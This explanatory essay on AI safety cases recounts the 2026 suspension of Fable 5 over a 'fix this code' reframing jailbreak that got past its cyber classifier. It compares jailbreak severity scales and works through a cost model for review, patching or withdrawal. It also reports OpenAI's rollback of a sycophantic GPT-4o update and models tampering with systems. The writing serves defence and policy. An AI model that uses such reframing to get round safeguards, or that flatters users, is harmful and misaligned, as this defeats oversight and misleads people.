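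The role of Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is unclear. The Wall Street Journal reported that Jassy had raised concerns about the models' guardrails with the White House. The Financial Times, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reported that Jassy had discussed broader worries about frontier models, not Anthropic's in particular.

Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued in these calls that the jailbreak was simple and that other available models could do the same things. Officials replied that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

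Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter was secret at first, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

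### Why an order about foreign nationals affected everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to the models, but it did not order the company to switch them off. Under the "deemed export" rule in export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Blocking foreign internet addresses therefore wouldn't have been enough to comply. Anthropic would also have had to identify foreign nationals among its users in the United States and its own staff.

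Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, that it had to disable both models for all customers to ensure compliance. It later explained that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick seems to have intended this result. According to a Wall Street Journal account that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick on Friday evening, "This means we can't have the model out." Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

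The directive's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, to restrict access for foreigners of every nationality. The rules on deemed exports also concern the release of technology, and a person who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It might argue that foreign companies could copy much of the model by training their own on its answers, but the essay describes this argument as weak. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Anthropic complied with the directive but objected publicly.

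The directive also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders in Project Glasswing. But Anthropic had already lifted the cyber safeguards for them, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 gave them nothing new.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The full Amazon report is not public. The most detailed outside account comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her for this (quoted in Willison, 2026).

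Moussouris describes the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos 5 and a Claude Opus model to "review the code for security issues", and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code". In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

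*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. A script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack the repair is meant to stop, so Moussouris and Anthropic may be describing the same output.

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos-class models.

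Moussouris objected to calling the technique a bypass. Programmers who defend software need a model to repair flaws, explain why the repairs matter and write tests for them, and attackers can ask for the same help in the same words. In Fortune's (2026) summary, Moussouris thought that the jailbreak was easy, but that Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

Anthropic called the researchers' technique a jailbreak, but a minor one that got through only requests the classifiers block as a safety margin. In a post published after the model's return, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four groups, according to whether it wants the classifiers to block them. It counts fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign. Finding flaws that other tools can also find is "low-risk dual use", which it blocks only as part of the margin. Developing exploits is "high-risk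 dual use", which the classifiers are supposed to block. By this scheme, most of what the researchers obtained was harmless, but the exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic argues that it was harmless because weaker models could produce it too.

The administration also had a reasonable worry. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it, and the fixed version reveals much of what a review would, because an attacker could compare it with the original to find the flaw. If a three-word change got past the classifier on easy code, it might also do so on code whose flaws only a Mythos-class model can find.

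### How the launch claims held up

The finding does not contradict Anthropic's claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak, since even the administration's public account did not describe the technique as universal. It also fits the warning that people would find some jailbreaks. On 12 June, Anthropic said it had aimed to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow and to make universal ones require a lot of resources. The "fix this code" technique required few, so Anthropic's defence depends on that technique being narrow.

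The outside partner's perfect score is still accurate, but it is now weaker evidence about attackers who disguise their requests. The partner's testers asked openly for help with attacks, while Amazon's researchers presented their request as maintenance. In the Model M example, this would undercut part of claim B, about the classifiers.

Anthropic also claimed that the safeguards kept Fable 5 from giving attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. Its comparison with weaker models shows that the examples in the report added little or no risk. But the researchers used known and planted flaws that all the models could find, so Fable 5 would have produced the same output whether or not the technique could unlock its dangerous abilities. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the evidence had almost no weight for or against the claim that the safeguards still blocked those abilities.

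Mowshowitz proposed an experiment that could settle this. Testers would take real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos 5 can find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 cannot. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would try to find and exploit it with Fable 5 and the "fix this code" technique, while others tried with the weaker models. A clear advantage for Fable 5 would show that the technique was dangerous. Mowshowitz expected no advantage. Anthropic's public account covers only the examples in the report and does not describe a test like this.

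The jailbreak that AISI developed within days, before the launch, arguably threatened the launch claims more than Amazon's finding did. Anthropic disclosed it and released the model anyway, relying on monitoring and repair to contain the consequences. On the public evidence, Amazon's weaker finding led to the shutdown because it reached officials who had the power to act and were not satisfied with Anthropic's answer.

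### Whether Anthropic refused to fix it

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. When Amodei refused, it "reluctantly" imposed the controls, which it wanted to lift once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. Sacks accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety after lobbying for Mythos to be regulated like a cyberweapon, and argued that a bypass that lets people operate such a weapon is serious almost by definition.

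Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". The source said the government would never have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated.

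Anthropic disputes that there was anything dangerous to fix, though it does not dispute that it left the model up on Friday afternoon. It says that at the time of the directive the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of one narrow jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. It objected that such a finding did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and warned that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer. It said it supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law.

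Officials also gave inconsistent conditions for restoring the models. Sacks said a patch would be enough, but on the evening of the order an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do little to meet that condition. Semafor reported a further motive, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. Mowshowitz cites reporting by The Verge that traces the suspicion to an unrelated incident some weeks earlier.

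Many security professionals sided with Anthropic, and a group of them signed an open letter asking the Commerce Secretary to lift the controls and re-examine the analysis behind them. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of what the jailbreak could do. Mowshowitz thought the finding too trivial to count as a jailbreak, but argued that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down when asked and made its case afterwards. Mowshowitz believed that the government needs to be able to demand a takedown in an emergency and that refusing was politically unwise.

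Other people were testing Fable 5 in the same week. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had investigated a researcher's separate claim to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* counted eleven known techniques that already worked on Fable 5. 0DIN is a bug bounty company that pays people to find jailbreaks, and its count does not measure how dangerous the outputs were. But if the count is even roughly right, the Amazon technique was one of many, and the government had no obvious reason to treat it differently from the others.

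### The return of the models

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, including the heads of its red team and safeguards team. Willison (2026) quoted a source who thought that, if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the dispute might come down to "an attitude fix". The administration refused the UK's request to exempt British users.

Mythos 5 came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had produced "significant progress", and allowed Anthropic to supply the model without a licence to a list of approved organisations. The exemption also covered their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The less restricted version returned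 first because its main safeguard is the choice of who may use it, and a list of approved users was easier to agree on than a classifier.

Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for its models. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the letter gave no further details.

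The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to the approved US organisations, and Anthropic was negotiating access for its other partners, including foreign ones.

Anthropic had meanwhile worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic said, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it, as before. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration, so the new classifier probably does little to keep these outputs from attackers. The classifier is more useful if the technique would also have worked on harder code.

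Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, though it did not say how many more, and promised to refine it. Moussouris had predicted in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure is evidence against her first claim, at least for this exact technique, but the extra blocking supports her second. After the model returned, she published a follow-up titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders".

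The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but the public knows CAISI's opinion only through Anthropic. If the report is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards whose failure had led to the order, though even strong safeguards can have a gap.

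Amazon also endorsed the result. Amy Herzog, chief information security officer of Amazon's cloud business, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the protections. Herzog judged that Fable 5 now offered stronger reasoning without giving adversaries "significant new security capabilities", but did not discuss whether the original safeguards were inadequate.

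As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks of Fable 5, and began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for rating jailbreak severity.

### What emerged later

S&P Global (2026) reported on 17 July that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, had told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that the law did not require such a review. He would neither confirm nor deny Jassy's reported call, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

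That evaluation does not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether CAISI had tested the Amazon technique before Lutnick sent the letter. CNAS still considered the severity of the jailbreak unresolved on 26 June. It recommended that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models before choosing a response. Anthropic says it made that comparison while working with the government during the two weeks after the shutdown.

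According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 as of 30 June, and no report of one appears to have become public since. Researchers now have a private channel for reporting one, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no such jailbreak exists.

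## How serious must a finding be to justify review, a patch or withdrawal?

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the Amazon researchers' finding was, and they had no agreed way to measure it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Jailbreaks are so common that if any one were enough to end access, no model would stay in use for long, so developers and governments need a way to separate serious findings from the rest.

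### Anthropic's draft severity scale

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with other companies. It borrowed the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A reviewer scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other available models. The top score, 4, is for output at expert level, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score is lower if attackers need expertise to tell the good output from the bad.
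- Breadth is the number of different attack tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

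The reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic's examples range from a database attack copied from common tutorials, at CJS-0, to a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many attack tasks, at CJS-4 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

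Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores across axes suits such a scale because adding points can represent multiplying risks, as with logarithms. If each point tripled the risk, three more points would mean 27 times the risk, whichever axes they came from. But adding scores can also give a public jailbreak that offers attackers modest help the same rank as a hard-to-find one that offers expert help.

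Anthropic added two rules that can override the sum. If capability gain is zero, the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. Reviewers may also use their judgement to raise the level, but never to lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous enough by itself (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a jailbreak that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones.

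The ban on lowering a level stops a company from arguing down a high total, but it does less to stop the company from giving a low score initially, because a zero for capability gain is enough to determine the result. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and decide alone when to update safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several of these companies.

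Based on Anthropic's evidence, the examples in the Amazon report would score zero for capability gain. But those examples involved only easy flaws. Before scoring the technique itself as zero, a reviewer would have to try it on the hardest tasks the model can do.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to illustrate how the capability gain from a jailbreak can shrink as public tools improve. Log4Shell is a flaw in a logging tool that a great deal of Java software uses. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the gain is zero, because every scanner now detects it.

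A CJS level therefore needs a date. It can also fall even if nobody fixes anything. If a company takes a year to respond to a jailbreak, the jailbreak may have dropped to CJS-0 by then, even though attackers had the advantage for most of the year.

### Other ways to score a jailbreak

Ben Hayum of CNAS proposed a different set of axes in June 2026, a few days before Anthropic first outlined its own.

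| What the reviewer asks | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak give attackers? | Capability gain | Unlocks: from minor or already available capabilities to severe harms otherwise out of reach |
| How widely does it work? | Breadth, across cyberattack tasks | Universality, within one domain or across several |
| Does it work on long tasks? | No separate axis | Depth: from one exchange to long agentic work |
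| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Who can get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion: from one skilled team to anyone who can copy a published prompt |
| What is the result? | One level, from 0 to 4 | A judgement on each axis, with no total |

Depth is the most useful axis in Hayum's proposal that Anthropic's scale lacks. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 at first worked only in single exchanges, but later worked in agentic tasks, where a model can carry out many steps of an attack by itself. The later version is clearly more serious on Hayum's axes, but a reviewer using Anthropic's scale would have to reflect the difference in one of the other scores. Hayum's universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work for biology or chemistry as well as hacking, while Anthropic's scale covers only cyberattacks. Both proposals consider whether attackers could get the same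 capability elsewhere.

*Jailbreak Evaluation*, from the bug bounty company 0DIN, gives a formula for scoring techniques from 0 to 10. The share of AI companies whose models a technique works on counts for 25% of the score, the share of models for 15%, flexibility across subjects for 30% and the danger of the output for 30%. A technique that works on every model therefore gets four points whatever it produces. On Anthropic's scale, a technique that draws the same output from every available model has a capability gain of zero. So the same discovery can rate high on 0DIN's scale and low on Anthropic's, because 0DIN's measures how much trouble the technique causes for the whole industry and Anthropic's measures how much one model adds to that trouble.

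*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) grades answers in a third way, on legitimization and enablement. These roughly mean whether an answer makes a harmful act seem acceptable and whether it helps someone carry it out. The benchmark compares how eight open-weight systems respond to the same requests with and without a jailbreak, across eleven hazard categories.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as CVSS-style and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its criteria. All three closely resemble axes in Anthropic's draft, so the industry seems to be settling on that approach.

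Security professionals have used CVSS for about two decades, with often discouraging results. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that choosing which software flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. CVSS does not consider whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and now uses a decision procedure that considers these factors.

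A jailbreak score has the same weakness, because a technique may be harmless against a customer service chatbot but dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems. Resilient Cyber also objects to companies owning the scale that rates their own products. It would prefer the work to move to a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Moving the scale from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum doesn't answer this objection, because the Forum's members are the companies whose models the scale would rate.

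### Should the baseline be what attackers already have?

Capability gain measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available models and tools already make possible. The alternative is to measure absolute risk, the harm people could do with the model regardless of what else is available. The choice between them can determine whether a finding counts as critical or negligible.

The case for judging findings by marginal risk is that a suspension is supposed to prevent harm. If attackers can get the same help from another model within minutes, suspending one model hardly slows them down, while the people who used it for defence lose it. Using this test also helps a small security team ignore jailbreaks that produce textbook material and spend its time on the few that give attackers help they couldn't easily get elsewhere.

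But every developer can use this argument at once. Suppose each new model enables attackers to do 10% more damage than the best model before it, and each developer calls that increase small. After ten releases, attackers can do about 2.6 times as much damage (1.1^10 ≈ 2.59). The baseline can also include a developer's own models. Of the eight models that Anthropic found could reproduce Fable 5's exploit demonstration, five were earlier Claude models.

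If a jailbreak's severity is judged by what it adds to the help available from other models, the least careful developer can set the standard. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 per model. If the baseline includes everything those two models will do once jailbroken, then a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks the same help has no capability gain, and Anthropic's stronger safeguards count for little. This applies only to help that those two models can give, which excludes the hacking abilities that only a Mythos-class model has.

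Marginal risk also fits badly with many safety cases, because their claims are absolute. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a fixed limit on the yearly probability of a disaster. Model M's claim B, that the classifiers stop nearly all dangerous requests, is also absolute. A universal jailbreak would show that B is false even if every other model on the market gave the same answers, so the finding would damage the case despite being rated CJS-0. M's developer could rewrite the top claim to say that M adds little to existing risk, but somebody with authority would have to approve that weaker claim.

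The industry has not settled on a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question that might benefit from common practice. The Forum's later report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), describes thresholds that a model crosses when, without extra safeguards, it could enable serious harm. This seems closer to an absolute standard.

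FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard for every developer in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Under this standard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak should reliably get a model to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks. FAR.AI argues that developers can meet it with published defences that several of them already use. The standard is therefore also relative, but it compares each developer with the more careful ones, so a developer can't use a careless competitor to justify weaker defences.

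The two measures can be used together. Marginal risk is better for judging whether switching off a particular model today would prevent harm, while an absolute floor is better for judging whether the model's safeguards are good enough, because the floor does not get easier to meet when somebody else's safeguards fail.

### Findings that a jailbreak scale cannot grade

All four of Anthropic's axes assume an attacker with a technique, but many findings that can undermine a safety case involve neither. If an engineer discovers that M's hacking tests ended too early, for example, there is no capability gain to score. A reviewer who scored this discovery on the scale anyway would get CJS-0, even though the developer might no longer know what M can do.

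The break-ins during tests at Anthropic's outside partner are another example. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models were running without cyber safeguards, as is usual in such tests, so there was nothing to jailbreak. Anthropic dealt with the incidents in its August Risk Report instead. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company cited cybersecurity incidents involving its models when it raised its rating for one category of risk, which includes models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic reached that rating by argument, without a formula, and an outsider cannot easily check why the incidents raised it by one step and not two.

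The severity of signs of misalignment has to be judged by different criteria. A reviewer would need to know how often the behaviour occurs, how much harm it could do where the model is deployed, whether monitoring would catch it, and whether the model hides it. The last two are hard to measure. The limitations Anthropic lists for its own argument include the possibility that models recognise tests more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than it believes. Nobody appears to have proposed a severity scale for findings like these, so a company has to work out which claims in the safety case they undermine and what could happen if those claims are false.

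### Three thresholds

A company cannot decide what to do from a severity score alone, because it has three separate decisions to make and each needs a different amount of evidence. To open a review, the company needs only a credible doubt about a claim that matters. To change the safeguards, it needs reason to think the problem is real and that the change would help. To end access, it needs to expect more harm from leaving the model on than from switching it off.

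A simple calculation shows how far apart these thresholds can be. Let *p* be the chance that the finding defeats the case, *L* the expected loss before a fix if it does, and *C* the cost of suspending the model for that time. Leaving the model on has an expected cost of *p* × *L*, so suspension is the better choice when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

Suppose *L* is $500 million and *C* is $20 million, both invented figures. The threshold is 20/500, or 4%. At a probability of 5%, the company should suspend the model even though the finding is probably a false alarm, because the possible loss is 25 times the cost of the suspension.

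Now suppose the fix takes ten days, and each day adds 50 to the loss and 2 to the cost. A review takes one day, costs 0.2 in staff time and establishes whether the finding defeats the case. If it does, the company suspends the model until the fix is ready. The table gives the expected total cost of four policies.

| Chance that the finding defeats the case | Ignore it | Review with the model on | Suspend during the review | Suspend for ten days without a review |
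|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 0.88 | 2.4 | 20 |
| 10% | 50 | 7 | 4 | 20 |

At 1%, for example, reviewing with the model on brings a certain loss of 0.2. There is also a 1% chance of losing 50 during the review and then another 18 over nine days of suspension, which adds 0.68 to the expected loss. The review is worth doing if *p* is above about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The threshold for suspension is more than 80 times higher. A real review may miss the problem, but one that misses half of all true defeaters is still worth doing if *p* is above about 0.09%.

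If *p* is above 4%, the same threshold as before, the company should suspend the model before investigating, because each day of suspension means a loss of 2 but prevents an expected loss of 50 × *p*. Below 4%, the model can stay on during the review, provided the review is done quickly. If the review drags on, the daily losses add up while the company relies on a safety case it has reason to doubt.

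The threshold for changing the safeguards falls in between. Suppose stricter classifiers would prevent 80% of the loss and cost 3 over the ten days because they also block harmless requests. They are worth switching on when 0.8 × 500 × *p* is more than 3, that is, when *p* is above 0.75%. Once they are on, suspension costs another 17 and prevents only the remaining loss of 100, so its threshold rises from 4% to 17%. A company with a good temporary fix ready can therefore justify leaving a model running in situations where another company would have to suspend it.

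The threshold depends on whose losses count. Most of *L* falls on the victims of attacks, while the company bears much of *C* in lost sales. If the company counts only 100 of the 500, it will wait to suspend the model until *p* reaches 20%. A government official has the opposite bias. If the official counts only 2 of the 20 that suspension costs the company and its customers, the threshold drops to 0.4%. Two people who agree about a jailbreak can still disagree about switching the model off, and a better severity scale would not resolve that disagreement.

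To account for marginal risk, *L* should include only the loss that suspension would prevent. If nine in ten attackers would move to another model, *L* falls from 500 to 50 and the threshold rises to 40%. Suppose instead that three companies sell models with the same flaw, and attackers can cause the full loss as long as any one of the models is available. A company that suspends its model alone prevents almost nothing, so it never has a reason to act. If all three suspend together, they prevent a loss of 500 at a total cost of 60, which is worthwhile when *p* is above 12%. Only an agreement between the companies, or a regulator with power over all of them, could bring about a joint suspension.

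Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely. *L* is particularly hard to estimate because it is an average that may hide a small chance of disaster. A certain loss of 500 and a 1% chance of losing 50,000 have the same average, but a cautious company would suspend sooner for the second because some disasters can't be repaired. The calculation is more useful for comparing the thresholds than for setting them, and the gap between the review and suspension thresholds is wide enough that it would remain even if the numbers were far off.

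### From a patch to permanent withdrawal

A company has many choices between leaving a model alone and shutting it down. *Deployment Corrections* (Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams, 2023), an early plan for responding to dangers that developers discover after release, describes most of them. It covers full shutdown as well as limits on who can use a model, how often, for what purposes and with which capabilities. The table adds the patches and rollbacks that companies have since used.

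| Response | What the company does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Blocks the reported technique | Variants may still work |
| Stricter safeguards | Blocks a wider range of requests | Harmless work suffers |
| Usage limits | Caps how much each user can ask for | Attackers can open more accounts |
| Feature limits | Turns off tools, internet access or long autonomous tasks | Customers lose functions they rely on |
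| Restricted uses | Forbids certain high-risk uses | The company has to detect violations |
| Restricted users | Bans suspects, or serves only people it has checked | Checks are slow and exclude legitimate users |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | The earlier version may have flaws of its own |
| Suspension | Ends access until it has a fix | Everyone loses the model |
| Withdrawal | Ends access with no date of return | Customers have to move elsewhere |

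The best response depends on which safety claim has failed, as well as on severity. If a jailbreak defeats M's classifiers but monitoring still works, a patch may be enough. If monitoring has failed too, the company can't see who is misusing M, and limiting access to users it has checked makes more sense. If M itself attacks outsiders, a classifier that looks for dangerous requests may not help, because no user made one. Turning off M's internet access would address the problem more directly. If an evaluation flaw leaves M's abilities unknown, the company will find it harder to choose a response, because it doesn't know what it is protecting against. It may have to limit access broadly until it has repeated the tests.

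Governments can also respond without changing the model. If a jailbreak makes a certain type of cyberattack easier, CNAS suggests that the government help likely targets strengthen their defences. This takes longer than a patch, but it protects them from attackers who use other models.

How quickly a company can respond depends on how well it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers keep control over access to their models, set up teams for this work, and get customers to accept in advance that a model may be restricted suddenly. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had developed a range of rapid responses to jailbreaks, with different trade-offs. After the Fable 5 shutdown, it said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised that for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids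 or banks, it would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it had confirmed the severity. But in that example the attack is already under way, and by the calculation above, a company should often act well before that point and before it is sure how severe the jailbreak is.

Permanent withdrawal makes sense mainly when the company sees no realistic way to repair the safety case. An indefinite suspension keeps adding to *C*, but leaving the model on keeps adding to *L*, so waiting does not favour either option. The balance usually changes when a safer model can do most of the same work. Customers then lose little if the old model is withdrawn, and even a modest doubt about its safety can be reason enough to withdraw it.

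### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even validating their doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. This behaviour did not require a jailbreak, and no government ordered the withdrawal.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an OpenAI model update. The company had changed several things in training, including adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated evaluations and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt that the model's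 behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy before release, and it launched the update on the basis of the good evaluation and trial results.

The testers' unease was an undercutting defeater. It gave OpenAI reason to doubt that the tests measured everything that mattered, though it did not prove that the update was harmful. The user trial was especially weak evidence because users tend to like a flattering model. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the good ratings were likely whether or not the model was sycophantic, so they had little weight. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy in a few days with very little effort, and the threshold for a review should be low when checking is that easy.

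OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, as a quick partial fix to reduce the harm while it prepared a full rollback. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback was less disruptive than a suspension would have been, because the previous version was ready and users never lost ChatGPT. Because *C* was so low, OpenAI did not need to show that the update had seriously hurt anyone before removing it.

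OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the measured results looked good. This is a sensible correction, but it only helps if decision-makers are willing to delay a launch because a tester senses that something is wrong with the model.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

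All of these responses assume that the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer cannot see what those users do, install a new classifier for them or cut them off. Users can also undo the model's refusal training by fine-tuning it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded open models from their plan for this reason.

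A developer can do little to withdraw a model once copies of its weights are circulating. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them publicly online. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the weights remained easy to find. A developer can still stop distributing a dangerous model, ask hosting sites and cloud companies to drop it, and offer a safer version. This may reduce casual use, but a determined attacker will keep the old copy.

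For an open-weight model, the developer therefore has to do most of the work of a safety case before release, and has to assume that nobody will use the safeguards. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an attempt to do this for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Its researchers acted as attackers and trained the model to be as dangerous as they could. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking challenges in a coding environment. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the capability level that OpenAI classed as high risk. The comparison with that level is an absolute test. OpenAI also ran a marginal test by comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models.

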